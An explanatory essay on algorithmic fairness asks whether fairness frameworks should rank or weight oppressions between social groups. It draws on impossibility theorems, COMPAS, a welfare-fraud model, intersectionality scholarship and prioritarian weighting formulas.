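# Should algorithmic fairness frameworks rank or weigh oppressions across groups?

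## The question and the concepts it needs

Algorithmic fairness research studies how automated systems treat people from different social groups when scoring them for a loan, a job interview, bail or a welfare check. The field drew wide attention in 2016, when journalists reported racial differences in the errors of a risk score used in American courts. A fairness framework is a set of rules for which groups to compare, what to measure in each, and how large a difference to tolerate. The operator often cannot remove every difference, so whoever writes the framework has to settle, openly or by default, whose disadvantage counts for more. One option is to rank or weigh groups by the oppression they have suffered.

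Suppose a city welfare office uses a computer model to flag benefit applications likely to contain errors. An official checks each flagged application, which delays it and subjects the applicant to many personal questions. The office can carry out 450 checks a year. Its staff notice that the model flags far more applicants with error-free applications in group A than in group B. The engineers propose a fix that, each year, would spare 30 of these applicants in group A, subject 35 in group B to a check they would otherwise have avoided, and miss five more applications with errors. If everyone counts equally, the fix harms more people than it helps. If officials have treated group A with suspicion for decades, does that change the comparison, and by how much?

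The figures are invented, but Amsterdam piloted a model of this kind, Smart Check, which used 15 data points. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register at Overheid.nl, the follow-up check was left to an employee. The Rainforest Journalism Fund, describing a reporting project on the experiment, says the city revised the model after tests revealed bias, but some biases, including one against women, remained in the live pilot, and the city then scrapped the system. It is not unusual for a repair to shift outcomes between groups. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested seven repair methods on tabular data and found that they tended to lower the selection rate of the most privileged group and raise that of the least privileged.

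### From a score to an error rate

The office's model gives each application a score, which estimates the chance that it contains an error. The office sets a cut-off, say 40%, and flags every application that scores above it. If the office later learns which applications contained errors, it can sort all the applications into a four-cell confusion table, by whether they were flagged and whether they contained an error. The table below does this for 1,000 applicants from each group. The first two columns of figures show the current system, with one cut-off for everyone. The last two show the system after the repair, which raises the cut-off to about 50% for group A and lowers it to about 32% for group B.

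| | A, common cut-off | B, common cut-off | A, own cut-off | B, own cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, has an error (true positives) | 200 | 100 | 175 | 120 |
| Flagged, has no error (false positives) | 100 | 50 | 70 | 85 |
| Not flagged, has an error (false negatives) | 100 | 50 | 125 | 30 |
| Not flagged, has no error (true negatives) | 600 | 800 | 630 | 765 |
| Base rate | 30% | 15% | 30% | 15% |
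| Selection rate | 30% | 15% | 24.5% | 20.5% |
| False positive rate | 14.3% | 5.9% | 10% | 10% |
| False discovery rate | 33.3% | 33.3% | 28.6% | 41.5% |
| False negative rate | 33.3% | 33.3% | 41.7% | 20% |

The base rate is how common the predicted outcome is in a group, here an application with an error. The selection rate is the share of the group that the system picks. People want to be picked in hiring but not in a fraud check, so a high selection rate can be good or bad for the group. The false negative rate is the share of faulty applications that the system misses.

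The remaining two rates, the false positive rate and the false discovery rate, are easy to confuse because both are calculated from the number of false positives. In group A, the common cut-off produces 100 false positives. The false positive rate is those 100 as a share of the 700 applicants whose papers were in order, or 14.3%. It matters to an applicant with correct papers because it is her risk of a pointless check. The false discovery rate is the same 100 as a share of the 300 applicants whom the system flagged, or 33.3%. It matters to an official opening a flagged file because it is the chance that the check is pointless.

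Group fairness, the approach that uses these terms, compares such rates between groups and requires equality, or parity, in one or more of them. With the common cut-off, the office has parity in the false discovery rate and the false negative rate, but blameless applicants in group A are more than twice as likely to be false positives as those in group B. Which rate should be equal depends partly on how the decision affects people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that only triggers a second look, and equal false positive rates for detention, where each false positive means detaining someone who would not have offended.

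### Why the operator has to choose

An operator might hope to satisfy every parity criterion and so avoid choosing. Arithmetic rules this out in nearly all real cases. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out the relation that ties the rates together. Write *p* for the base rate, and FPR, FDR and FNR for the false positive, false discovery and false negative rates:

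FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same FDR and the same FNR, every term on the right of the formula is equal except *p*, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher FPR. The formula gives 0.43 × 0.5 × 0.67, or 14.3%, for group A and 0.18 × 0.5 × 0.67, or 5.9%, for group B. The repair in the last two columns equalises the false positive rates at 10%, but 41.5% of flags in group B are then mistaken, against 28.6% in group A.

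In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) gives the counts behind its report. Among defendants who had no later arrest, COMPAS had labelled as high risk 805 of the 1,795 who were Black (44.9%) and 349 of the 1,488 who were white (23.5%). The developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both races, a property called calibration. Both sides' figures were correct. The base rate of rearrest was 51% among the Black defendants and 39% among the white ones, and when base rates differ that much, an imperfect score cannot be calibrated and also have equal error rates for both groups.

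Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the general result. A score can meet three conditions at once only when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal: it is calibrated within each group, people who turn out to have the predicted outcome get the same average score in both groups, and so do people who turn out not to have it. Settling for approximate equality does not help much, since the data must then come close to one of those two situations. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, consider three ideals, which are the same distribution of scores in both groups, equal error rates, and the same meaning for each score. They show that when base rates differ, no two of these can hold together unless the score is perfect or carries no information. They also prove that if the groups' data differ at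 all, a model that passes any finite list of criteria will fail some criterion not on the list, so adding more criteria does not solve the problem.

Base rates are open to dispute. COMPAS uses data on arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who offends. A welfare office that has investigated one group more closely will have found more errors in that group. This matters a good deal when an operator interprets a gap between groups, but the operator still has to act on the available records. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) interpret the impossibility results with this problem in mind. A decision-maker controls only their own predictions, which cannot undo everything that produced the data, and so needs some basis for deciding which discrepancy to work on.

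### A disparity is not an oppression

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in how a system treats them or how well it works for them, such as the gap between 14.3% and 5.9%. These measurements can mislead. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, shows that standard checks often report violations that are little more than noise in small intersectional groups. Members of an intersectional group share two or more attributes, as disabled migrants do, and their disadvantage may not equal the sum of the disadvantages linked to each attribute.

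An oppression is a lasting social structure that disadvantages a group. Frye (2013), in *Oppression*, an essay first published in 1983, compared it to a birdcage. No single wire would stop the bird, and only someone who looks at the whole cage can see why the bird can't leave. Frye added that people can be miserable without being oppressed. Frye's bird has no way out, which is too strong for many real cases, and lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare soften the definition to a set of structures that unjustly subordinate people because of their group. Young (2014), in *Five Faces of Oppression*, stresses that such a structure needs no tyrant. Ordinary habits and institutional rules can sustain it while most of the people involved are just doing their jobs.

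A European pension case shows that a disparity and a structural disadvantage can fall on different groups. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) discusses *YS v NK*, in which an austerity measure had cut a type of large pension and the applicant argued that it discriminated against older men. The Advocate General, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, answered that any heavier effect on men would arise because men still earned more than women and held more of the management posts. So the measure may well have produced a disparity against men, even though no structure was holding men down. Women did face a structural disadvantage in pay and promotion, yet the measure produced no disparity against them because so few of them had large pensions to cut.

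Statistical measures capture the size of a gap between groups but not its cause. Fazelpour and Lipton give the example of American university admissions, where the gaps in representation between white and East Asian students and between white and Black students both violate parity. The gap that appears to favour East Asian students arose despite past discrimination against them, whereas discrimination produced the gap between white and Black students.

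Discrimination law addresses oppression indirectly, by restricting unequal treatment based on protected attributes such as race, sex, age or disability. Weerts and colleagues point out that these attributes serve both as categories of identity and as stand-ins for historical disadvantage. The attribute of sex covers both men and women, whereas a claim about oppression identifies one of them as the oppressed group.

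### Fundamental, urgent, first in line

People who argue about ranking oppressions are often arguing about different things. Some want to know which oppression is more fundamental, meaning that it causes or explains the others. Young mentions Marxist attempts to treat racism and sexism as effects of class domination. That is a claim about how society works, and evidence about wages or housing could bear on it. Others want to know which oppression is more urgent, meaning that its victims need relief soonest. An oppression can be urgent without causing or explaining the others. The operator of a particular system faces the narrower question of which disparity that system should reduce first. The answer depends on what the system gets wrong, for whom, and what the operator can change.

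One person can answer each question differently without contradiction. A member of the welfare office's board might believe that class underlies most other forms of oppression, that violence against undocumented migrants is the most pressing wrong in the city, and that the office should first reduce false flags on disabled applicants, because the model is worst at reading their irregular medical expenses. To derive an instruction for the model from a belief about society, the board member also needs premises about the model. A fairness framework has to answer the operator's question, though beliefs about the other two may influence its answer.

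That answer can be a ranking or a weighting. A ranking sets an order of priority, such as addressing group A's claim first whatever the effect on group B. A weighting uses a number to set how much a harm to one group counts relative to the same harm to another. If a wrongful check on someone in group A counts twice as much as one on someone in group B, the 30 people whom the repair spares count as 60 against the 35 whom it burdens, and the office should go ahead (leaving aside the five missed errors). The break-even weight is 35/30, or about 1.17. A weight of one is also a choice, and under it the office leaves things as they are.

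### Who receives the weight, and what a limit limits

Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, a survey of recruitment software, ask whether algorithmic fairness should be symmetrical, meaning that it doesn't decide in advance which groups are privileged and which are disadvantaged. They call this an important normative question, "seldom acknowledged in the fairness literature", and note that it affects the choice of measure. One common measure in hiring, the lowest group's selection rate divided by the highest group's, is symmetrical. If an employer invites 20% of women and 40% of men to interview, the result is 0.5, and it would be the same if the two rates were swapped.

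A framework can weight groups unequally based on present disadvantage or on a named group. Weight by present disadvantage goes to whichever group is worse off now. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) lists two principles that can work this way. One, based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls, judges a system by how the worst-off group fares. The other, prioritarianism, gives extra weight to the welfare of disadvantaged groups. Weight by named group goes to a group specified in advance, usually because of its history. The measure in *B-Fair* (2026), a method for comparing how a system treats similar people in different places, has two versions. The symmetric version counts a large gap in either direction. The directional version counts a gap only when the person who does worse lives in the area with more residents from the protected group, which the paper describes as a normative choice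 about the direction of harm.

In the welfare office, weighting by present disadvantage and weighting by named group give the same result as long as group A has the higher false positive rate, which is probably why people confuse them. Suppose a new data source then raises group B's rate to 16% while group A's falls to 9%. The extra weight would move to group B if it were based on present disadvantage, but would stay with group A if it were based on named group. "Worse off" also needs a measure, since a group can fare well inside one system and badly in the society around it. A group can also match another on false positives and fare worse on false discoveries, as group B does after the repair.

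Frameworks also set limits. An aggregate disparity budget caps a single number that combines the disparities of all groups. A per-group limit separately caps the disparity each group may suffer, or guarantees each group a minimum standard. Both limits constrain the result, and a group-specific cut-off is one way of reaching it. Such a cut-off requires a different score for the same decision depending on a person's group. If the office promises that no group's false positive rate will exceed 15%, the common cut-off already meets that limit. If it promises 10%, it can adopt separate cut-offs, raise the common cut-off and catch fewer errors, or pay for a better model.

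Long observes that when base rates differ and the score is calibrated, exactly equal false positive rates require different cut-offs for different groups. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) finds that several other parity criteria also require different cut-offs, assuming the decision-maker wants the best overall result that parity allows. If a court must make its predictions equally reliable in both groups, the best available policy can even be to release the highest-risk defendants in one group.

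## Arguments against ranking oppressions

Much of the debate about ranking oppressions comes from political movements whose members disagreed about which oppression to fight first. Marxists tended to put class first. In the late 1960s, women who had worked in the American civil-rights and anti-war movements founded groups such as the Redstockings and New York Radical Feminists, which put sex first. Kate Millett argued in *Sexual Politics* (1970) that men's power over women is the pattern for all other power, and that all other systems of oppression will continue until men give up their supremacy. The argument for putting race first was often practical. The Combahee River Collective (1977), a Black feminist group in Boston, recalled accusations that Black feminism divides the Black struggle, which implies that sexism can wait.

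The root metaphor in these claims is ambiguous. Rowland (1990) explains in *Radical feminism* that "radical" means "pertaining to the root" and that radical feminists look at the roots of women's oppression. Someone can look for those roots without holding Millett's much stronger view that women's oppression is itself the root of racism or poverty.

In *Sister Outsider*, Lorde (1984), a Black lesbian poet and essayist, found racism or sexism in every socialist country she had visited, and concluded that ending them takes more than abolishing capitalism. This is decent evidence that removing class domination is not enough to end racism and sexism. It is weaker evidence against the claim that class domination gave rise to them, because a practice can outlive its cause, and a Marxist may deny that those countries had abolished class.

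### Five meanings of "fundamental"

The feminist scholars Alison Jaggar and Paula Rothenberg noticed that people who call women's oppression the most fundamental may mean any of five things:

1. Women were the first oppressed group in history.
2. Women's oppression is the most widespread, and exists in virtually every known society.
3. It is the hardest to remove, and will survive other changes such as the end of class society.
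4. It causes its victims the most suffering, even if prejudice hides some of that suffering.
5. It provides a model for understanding every other oppression.

Different criteria for ranking oppressions can produce different orders. Sexism is older and more widespread than the enslavement of Black people in the United States, and it has proved harder to remove than legal slavery, which ended in 1865. Yet many people would say that slavery inflicted more suffering on each of its victims. Even "most suffering" is ambiguous. If one oppression causes ten million people one unit of suffering each, and another causes one million people five units each, the first causes more suffering in total and the second causes more per person.

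Any ranking of oppressions also depends on place. Hancock (2011), in *Solidarity Politics for Millennials*, notes that people in India may understand caste much better than race. Caste would rank well below sex if oppressions were ranked by the number of societies they affect, but that wouldn't settle which does more harm in an Indian village. Writers have also differed on which oppression to use as a model for explaining others. Millett took sexism as the pattern for other oppressions, whereas Simone de Beauvoir explained women's position partly by comparing it with racism, antisemitism and colonialism. Gines, in *Comparative and Competing Frameworks of Oppression*, describes sharp criticism of Beauvoir for using other people's suffering to argue about the oppression of white women.

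None of this rules out ranking, since each of the five questions could have a true answer. The mistake is to treat an answer to one question as settling another, for example by assuming that the oldest oppression must also cause the most suffering.

### People live several oppressions at once

Lorde's essay "There Is No Hierarchy of Oppressions" (1983) begins with her position as a Black lesbian. An attack on Black people was a lesbian and gay issue, she wrote, because thousands of lesbians and gay men are Black, and an attack on gay people was a Black issue for the same reason. Her argument is roughly that some people live under several oppressions, any one of which can wreck a life while the others receive attention. A movement that puts one oppression first therefore asks some of its own members to go on bearing the rest, which people who want liberation for everyone can't justify. Lorde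 thought that racism, sexism and heterosexism share a source, but she did not treat any of them as the source of the others.

The Combahee River Collective similarly found it difficult to separate race, class and sex oppression because its members most often experienced them at the same time. They gave the example of white men raping Black women as a weapon of political repression, which they called neither solely racial nor solely sexual. They would not separate from Black men, whom they needed as allies against racism. They also doubted that a socialist revolution would free them unless it was feminist and anti-racist.

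The claim about experience is hard to dispute, but the conclusion about priorities needs more support, because people can rank their tasks without ranking the oppressions behind them. The Collective did so itself. When membership dropped during its first summer, the remaining members seriously discussed opening a refuge for battered women in a Black neighbourhood, at a time when Boston had no refuge. They also declared a particular commitment to struggles in which race, sex and class all play a part. So they seem to have looked for unmet need and for overlap between oppressions, and neither test requires deciding whether racism is worse than sexism. In the welfare office from the previous section, the overlap test would favour a repair that helps applicants whom the model misjudges on several grounds at once.

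At one point the Collective did rank groups. Its members wrote that if Black women were free, everyone else would have to be free too, since Black women's freedom would require destroying all systems of oppression. On this view, a movement should start with the people oppressed by the most systems. The inference works only if Black women face every system of oppression. The Collective named racial, sexual, heterosexual and class oppression, but a society could abolish all four and still shut disabled people out of work.

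### Combined oppressions are not sums

A common shortcut is to give people a point for each disadvantaged attribute and rank whoever has the most points first. Crenshaw, the legal scholar who coined the term "intersectionality", made the best-known argument against this in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989). She argued that Black women's experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". A count based on the experience of Black men and white women will therefore misdescribe Black women's experience.

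Crenshaw's evidence came from American employment cases. In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five Black women argued that the company's seniority system continued the effects of past discrimination. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in seniority-based layoffs during a recession. The court found no sex discrimination in the company's earlier hiring because it had employed women throughout the period, though all of them were white. The court dismissed the race claim and recommended that the women join a separate race case against the company. It would not let them combine the two claims because it feared this would create a "super-remedy". Crenshaw points out that white men who sue for reverse discrimination also combine race and sex, and she found no case in which a court had rejected their claim for that reason.

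The philosopher Elizabeth Spelman made a related point in *Inessential Woman* (1988). She imagined a customs hall with doors for categories such as "men", "Asian-American" and "lower-class", where people who belong together may end up far apart, depending on which trait the doors sort first. Fox (2016) retells this image in *"Priorities of Arrangement" or a "Hierarchy of Oppressions?"* and finds a real example in the 1965 edition of the Dewey Decimal Classification, which libraries use to shelve books. Its editors considered four classes for a book on the labour of elderly Black women slaves and declared the class for aged workers correct, so anyone browsing by race, sex or slavery would miss the book.

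Face analysis provides an example of disadvantages that do not simply add up. Kong (2022), in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, cites Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's test of systems from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classified people's gender from photographs. The error rates ran from 0.0 to 0.3% for white men, 1.7 to 7.1% for white women, 0.7 to 12.0% for Black men and 20.8 to 34.7% for Black women. If the two disadvantages simply added up, even the highest rates for white women and Black men would predict only 19.1% for Black women, which is below the lowest rate measured for them.

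Even without any adding, the same figures show that every one of these systems served Black women worst. The objection rules out any score that infers a group's position from a list of its attributes, including a rule that doubles a person's weight for each protected attribute. An operator can still measure an intersectional group directly and compare the result with other groups' results.

The library case needs a similar qualification. A librarian has to put one trait first when shelving a book, because it can stand in only one place, but not when cataloguing it, because a catalogue can list the book under several headings.

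### Splitting groups, and where to stop

Measuring a group's disadvantage directly can fail to prove discrimination when the group is small. Crenshaw describes *Moore v Hughes Helicopters*, in which a Black woman alleged discrimination in promotion. Between 1976 and 1979, white men held between 70.3 and 76.8% of first-level supervisory jobs at the company, and Black women between 0 and 2.2%. The court doubted that she could represent white women and would not let her use the figures for all women or for all Black workers. That left her with the figures for Black women alone, a group so small that two more promotions would have produced the expected share, and the court did not accept them as proof of discrimination.

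Most computer scientists who use the idea of intersectionality have applied it by measuring more groups. Under the definition that Kong criticises, an algorithm is intersectionally fair if some statistic, such as the approval rate, is roughly equal across every combination of protected attributes. The reason for this definition is sound. Michael Kearns and colleagues imagined a classifier that approves every Black man and every white woman and nobody else. If the groups are of equal size, it approves half of the applicants of each sex and each race, so it passes every check on a single attribute even though it rejects all Black women.

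Kong first objects that this approach addresses intersecting attributes but misses intersecting oppressions. The face systems did badly on Black women because few Black women appeared in the training data. Kong raises the possibility that the crowdworkers who collected the photographs treated white faces and male faces as typical, and adds that the large technology companies employed few Black women who might have noticed. Equal error rates would not change these conditions. Still, a woman whom a system no longer misclassifies is better off, even if no one has fixed the labour market behind it.

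The second complaint is a dilemma. Suppose the operator seeks parity across every possible subgroup. With *n* yes-or-no attributes there are 2ⁿ subgroups, so 30 attributes give more than a billion. Even ten attributes would divide an office's 2,000 applicants into 1,024 subgroups of about two people each, too few for a meaningful error rate. Further splitting eventually leaves only individuals, and Kong doubts that parity between individuals specifically addresses racism or sexism.

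To limit how many subgroups a fairness test must cover, Kearns and colleagues propose protecting only those with enough data for a reliable test. Kong replies that oppression is one reason people are missing from the data, so this rule may exclude those who most need protection. The designer Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary, has described going through an airport body scanner that required the operator to select "male" or "female". The scanner raised an alarm either way. No parity check on male and female travellers would reveal this problem. Kong concludes that any such limit is open to the charge of arbitrary selection, the fault that subgroup parity was meant to fix.

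The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because sample size isn't the only possible reason to stop dividing groups. One of Kong's own examples suggests another. At a hypothetical company, Asian women are hardly ever promoted, Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees do well, and Asian men with citizenship and West Coast degrees do badly. Kong asks whether the West Coast men need protection too, or whether their result is a coincidence while the women's reflects discrimination. Anyone who can answer has a principled reason to protect one group and not the other. But the answer depends on a judgement about which social structures do serious harm, and whoever draws up the list of protected groups on that basis gives some groups priority and leaves the others with no protection.

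### No common scale

Young raises a more basic problem than how to add up attributes. No single set of criteria describes every group's oppression, because oppression has five "faces" that combine differently in different groups. Exploitation transfers the results of one group's labour to another. Marginalization shuts people out of useful work and social life. Powerlessness means taking orders and rarely giving them. Cultural imperialism treats the dominant group's outlook as the norm and everyone else's as a deviation. The fifth face is violence. Young writes that theorists who looked for a single set of criteria ended up in "fruitless disputes about whose oppression is more fundamental or more grave".

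This argument against ranking has three premises. First, groups suffer different mixtures of Young's five faces of oppression. Second, violence and powerlessness can't be measured in a common unit, which philosophers call being incommensurable. Third, ranking every group against every other would require such a unit. It follows that no complete ranking exists. Young's examples make the second premise plausible. An old person may have plenty of money and still be marginal, with nothing useful to do and little self-respect. A factory worker has a recognised place in society, but their work enriches someone else. It is far from obvious which of them is more oppressed.

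Comparing groups one face at a time can still produce a ranking, though an incomplete one. If group X is at least as badly off as group Y on all five faces, and worse off on at least one, then X is worse off overall, and we don't have to weigh the faces against each other to conclude this. The result is a partial ordering, which ranks only some pairs of groups. It ranks more pairs when the faces tend to go together. If they were unrelated, one group would be worse off on all five in only about one pair in sixteen (2 × ½⁵). In real societies they tend to go together, since people whom employers shut out often suffer violence and contempt too, so the ordering should rank more pairs than that. Young also makes comparisons. She says that the groups are obviously not oppressed to the same extent, and she calls marginalization "perhaps the most dangerous form of oppression" because it can expose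 people to severe deprivation and even extermination.

A similar method works for weights. The welfare office's repair spares 30 applicants in group A and burdens 35 in group B. Leaving aside the missed errors, its benefits and harms are equal when group A's weight is about 1.17. Suppose the board members disagree about the weight, but all put it between 1.5 and 3. They can approve the repair without agreeing on a number. If their weights run from 1 to 2, the method doesn't settle whether to approve it.

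A board that declines to rank two harms has not shown that they deserve equal weight, because the harms may be incomparable rather than tied. A small change to one harm can distinguish these cases. Suppose the board cannot decide whether a two-week delay for disabled applicants is worse than intrusive questioning of migrants. If the two harms were exactly equal, shortening the delay by a day would make the questioning clearly worse. If the board is just as undecided after that change, the harms were not equal.

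Saying that these oppressions cannot be ranked does not help an engineer who has time for only one repair this year. Some people will keep receiving false flags whether or not the engineer makes it. Lorde and Young were writing about movements and whole societies, and a defender of their view could fairly answer that the office should hire another engineer. Sometimes that is right, and claims of scarcity deserve scrutiny. But until someone approves the budget, the office needs a procedure for the cases that its partial ordering leaves open. It could take the groups in turn, ask the applicants which error harms them most, or draw lots, which at least does not require pretending that the claims are equal.

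### Competition between groups

In 1993 the Chicana feminist Elizabeth Martínez spoke with Angela Davis at a forum in San Diego on building coalitions. She said that people could work together in various ways but that competition over hierarchies should not prevail, summing this up as "No Oppression Olympics!" The phrase caught on as a criticism of groups that compete to be recognised as the most oppressed.

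Hancock developed the criticism into an argument against some people's view that those who belong to more marginalised categories deserve a larger share of the remedies. This view invites the question "Who has it toughest?" and gives every group a reason to insist on its own answer. Groups then put their effort into the contest and lose allies they need in order to win anything. Crenshaw saw a similar problem in *Moore*. When the law separates Black women's claims from everyone else's, better-placed workers are probably wiser to protect their own advantage than to join others in challenging the whole promotion system.

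Hancock gives a 2007 example of an alliance that held. The radio presenter Don Imus used racist and sexist terms to insult the Rutgers University women's basketball team, which had eight women of colour and two white women. The president of the National Organization for Women joined civil-rights leaders and two national organisations of Black women in demanding the end of his show, and CBS fired him a week after the remark. Nobody argued about whether racism or sexism was the real offence. Within months, though, Imus had a $20 million settlement and a contract with another network, and Hancock concedes that recognising several categories at once is necessary but not sufficient.

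Showing that rankings break alliances would require comparing coalitions that ranked their members' claims with coalitions that did not. The Imus case is only one success without a ranking, and it involved a single insult that offended everyone at once, with no money to divide. The argument is also about the consequences of ranking, so it could be true that one group suffers more even if it is unwise to say so at a coalition meeting. And if a fund or an engineer's time is limited, groups will compete for it whether or not anybody publishes a ranking. A published rule might even reduce conflict by giving people something definite to argue about.

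Hancock proposes to treat race, class, gender and sexual orientation as "equal but not identical" threats to freedom and equality. The phrase is attractive as a coalition slogan, but read literally it ranks all four equally, which requires the common scale that Young said was missing. Hancock seems aware of this, since she adds that research on intersectionality no longer assumes in advance that the categories carry equal quantitative weight.

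### Claims belong to persons

An individualist doubts that groups have claims at all, while the critics discussed so far accept that groups matter but doubt that anyone can rank them. Young quotes the philosopher George Sher, who holds that there are as many groups as there are combinations of people, and that it is "mere favoritism" to give racial and sexual groups a claim to equal treatment because they are highly visible while ignoring all the other combinations. On this view, only persons can suffer or have claims, so no one's claim should count for more because of the group they belong to.

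Young answers that a social group is more than a set of people who share an attribute, because its history and social status shape its members' lives, sometimes against their will. In Vichy France, some people of Jewish descent no longer thought of themselves as Jewish, but others labelled them as Jews anyway and treated them accordingly. This answers the charge of favouritism well, because people whom the state has singled out differ from people who happen to own the same make of car. It doesn't answer the rest of the objection, because a group can be real, and its history terrible, without having a claim over and above those of its members.

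The individualist case against weighting by group is strongest when two people suffer the same thing. Suppose a welfare office gives a pointless check on someone in group A twice the weight of an identical check on a woman in group B. She may be poorer and sicker than most of group A, and can ask why her check counts for less. The best answer is that the same check often does more harm to one person than to another. Another letter asking about bank statements may well do more harm to someone whose family the office treated as suspects for twenty years than to their neighbour.

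An individualist can accept that answer, because the extra harm falls on a person. Suppose a check does twice as much harm to anyone with such a history, and that 60% of the affected applicants in group A have one, against 10% in group B. The average check then does 1.6 units of harm in group A and 1.1 in group B. The repair prevents 48 units (30 × 1.6) and causes 38.5 (35 × 1.1), so the office has a reason to make it even though no group's claim counts for more than another's. Membership of group A is used only as evidence of harm, and it is rather crude evidence because the 40% with no such history get the same credit as the rest. If the office knew each applicant's history, it could stop asking about groups. The objection also leaves room for the extra weight that prioritarians give to people who are badly off, as long as it goes to persons, but not for extra weight given to a named group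 regardless of what has happened to the individual.

A consistent individualist has to give up parity criteria as well as ranking, because both compare groups. Someone who counts only persons would see the unequal false positive rates under the office's common cut-off as 150 people whom officials would trouble needlessly, whatever their group. The gap between the rates would matter only if it showed that the model assessed some of those people by something other than their own applications.

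## Arguments for giving some groups more weight

There are three separate arguments for giving some groups more weight. The first is for giving extra weight to people who are badly off, which even a strict individualist can accept. The second concerns models that work worse for disadvantaged people, and the third concerns what institutions owe to people they have wronged. Someone can reject any of these and keep the rest. The three arguments can favour different groups, but they often favour the same one, which is probably why people treat them as one argument.

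### Priority to the worse off

The philosopher Derek Parfit used the name "Priority View" for the idea that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, state this as a rule for distributing a scarce resource: the more a person already has, the less moral value there is in giving them more. This view differs from wanting equality. If two people can have either 1 and 10 units of something or 1 unit each, a supporter of the Priority View prefers 1 and 10, while someone who cares only about the gap has to prefer 1 each, although it helps nobody.

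Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, give a version for two groups. The operator should choose the decision rule that maximises

*k* × E(U of the worst-off group) + E(U of the better-off group), with *k* > 1

Here E(U) is expected utility, the average benefit or harm that a group's members get from the decisions, and *k* is the extra weight. Suppose an employment agency can allocate training places between two equally large groups of jobseekers in three ways. The table shows each group's average gain in monthly income and the weighted sum for three values of *k*.

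| | Group A | Group B | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | €40 | €80 | **120** | 160 | 240 |
| System Y | €50 | €66 | 116 | **166** | 266 |
| System Z | €54 | €56 | 110 | 164 | **272** |

With no priority (*k* = 1), the agency should choose X. It should switch to Y once *k* passes 1.4, and to Z once *k* passes 2.5.

Dividing the sum by *k* doesn't change which system scores highest, and it leaves E(U of the worst-off group) + E(U of the better-off group)/*k*. As *k* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, and in the limit only the worst-off group's result matters. This limit is maximin, the rule of choosing the option in which the worst-off group does best, which Rawls defended for the basic institutions of a society. Maximin is a severe rule, since it selects Z in the example and would still do so if Y gave group B €6,600 instead of €66.

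Giving more weight to a disadvantaged group's outcomes can also protect it from a badly chosen standard of equality. Baumann and colleagues imagine a cancer drug that causes more side effects in a minority because earlier trials included too few of its members. Patients lose 0.4 of a healthy year if untreated, 0.8 if treated with side effects, and nothing if treated without them. Treatment therefore helps on average only when the risk of side effects is below 50%, and the hospital already treats everyone below that level. To equalise treatment rates, it might start treating minority patients with a 60% risk, who would lose an average of 0.48 of a year instead of 0.4. A prioritarian, who gives more weight to benefits for the worse off, would leave these patients untreated.

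The formula names no group and gives the weight *k* to whichever group does worst, so it weights by present disadvantage. But because it adds group averages, *k* is the weight on a person only if the groups are the same size. If group A has 100 members and group B has 900, an extra euro for one member of A raises A's average nine times as much as an extra euro for one member of B raises B's. Even *k* = 1 then favours individuals in the smaller group nine to one.

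The other detail is that a companion paper, *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), identifies the worst-off only by what people gain or lose through the system's decisions, not by how well off they are otherwise. By that measure, millionaires could be the worst-off group if a bank's model served them slightly less well than others. Parfit's reasoning is about how well people's lives go, so it doesn't give the millionaires priority.

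### Models that work worse for disadvantaged people

In *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), the philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that a prediction can be unjust before anyone acts on it. They hold that a model is unjust if someone could make it work better for systematically disadvantaged groups without making it disproportionately worse for advantaged ones.

Suppose disabled people make up 10% of a welfare office's applicants, and a change to its model would raise accuracy by four percentage points for them and lower it by one point for everyone else. Overall accuracy would fall by half a point (0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 1), so an engineer who looked only at the total would reject the change. Lazar and Stone would presumably support it. They do not specify how large a loss is "disproportionate", so their principle does not determine how much extra weight a group should get.

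They argue that sensors, censuses and medical studies tend to be designed with advantaged people as the norm, and so work less well for everyone else. The resulting poorer knowledge about disadvantaged people helps keep them disadvantaged. Developers therefore have reason to favour these groups, both to remedy past bias and to avoid taking part in it in future. According to the MINT Lab, both philosophers' research group, worse performance can justify moral criticism of a model regardless of its downstream effects.

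This argument may not be fully independent of outcomes, because keeping people disadvantaged is itself an effect, if a diffuse one. Lazar and Stone can reply that taking part in an injustice may be wrong even when one participant makes no difference, as many people think about buying stolen goods. Anyone who rejects that reply can still object to the model's consequences, but then predictive justice adds little to an ordinary concern for outcomes.

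For Lazar and Stone, a model's underperformance counts as a wrong only if it is avoidable. The philosopher Brian Hedden imagines people carrying coins of known bias, and a predictor that reads each coin's bias correctly. If people with different coins sit in different rooms, the predictor's error rates will differ between the rooms, though nobody has wronged anyone. Lazar and Stone accept that such a gap is just a statistical artefact, but they contrast it with exam-monitoring software that works worse on darker skin partly because camera makers treated lighter skin as normal. They also think the wrong is more serious when a state or a big technology company endorses the model than when a small contractor does.

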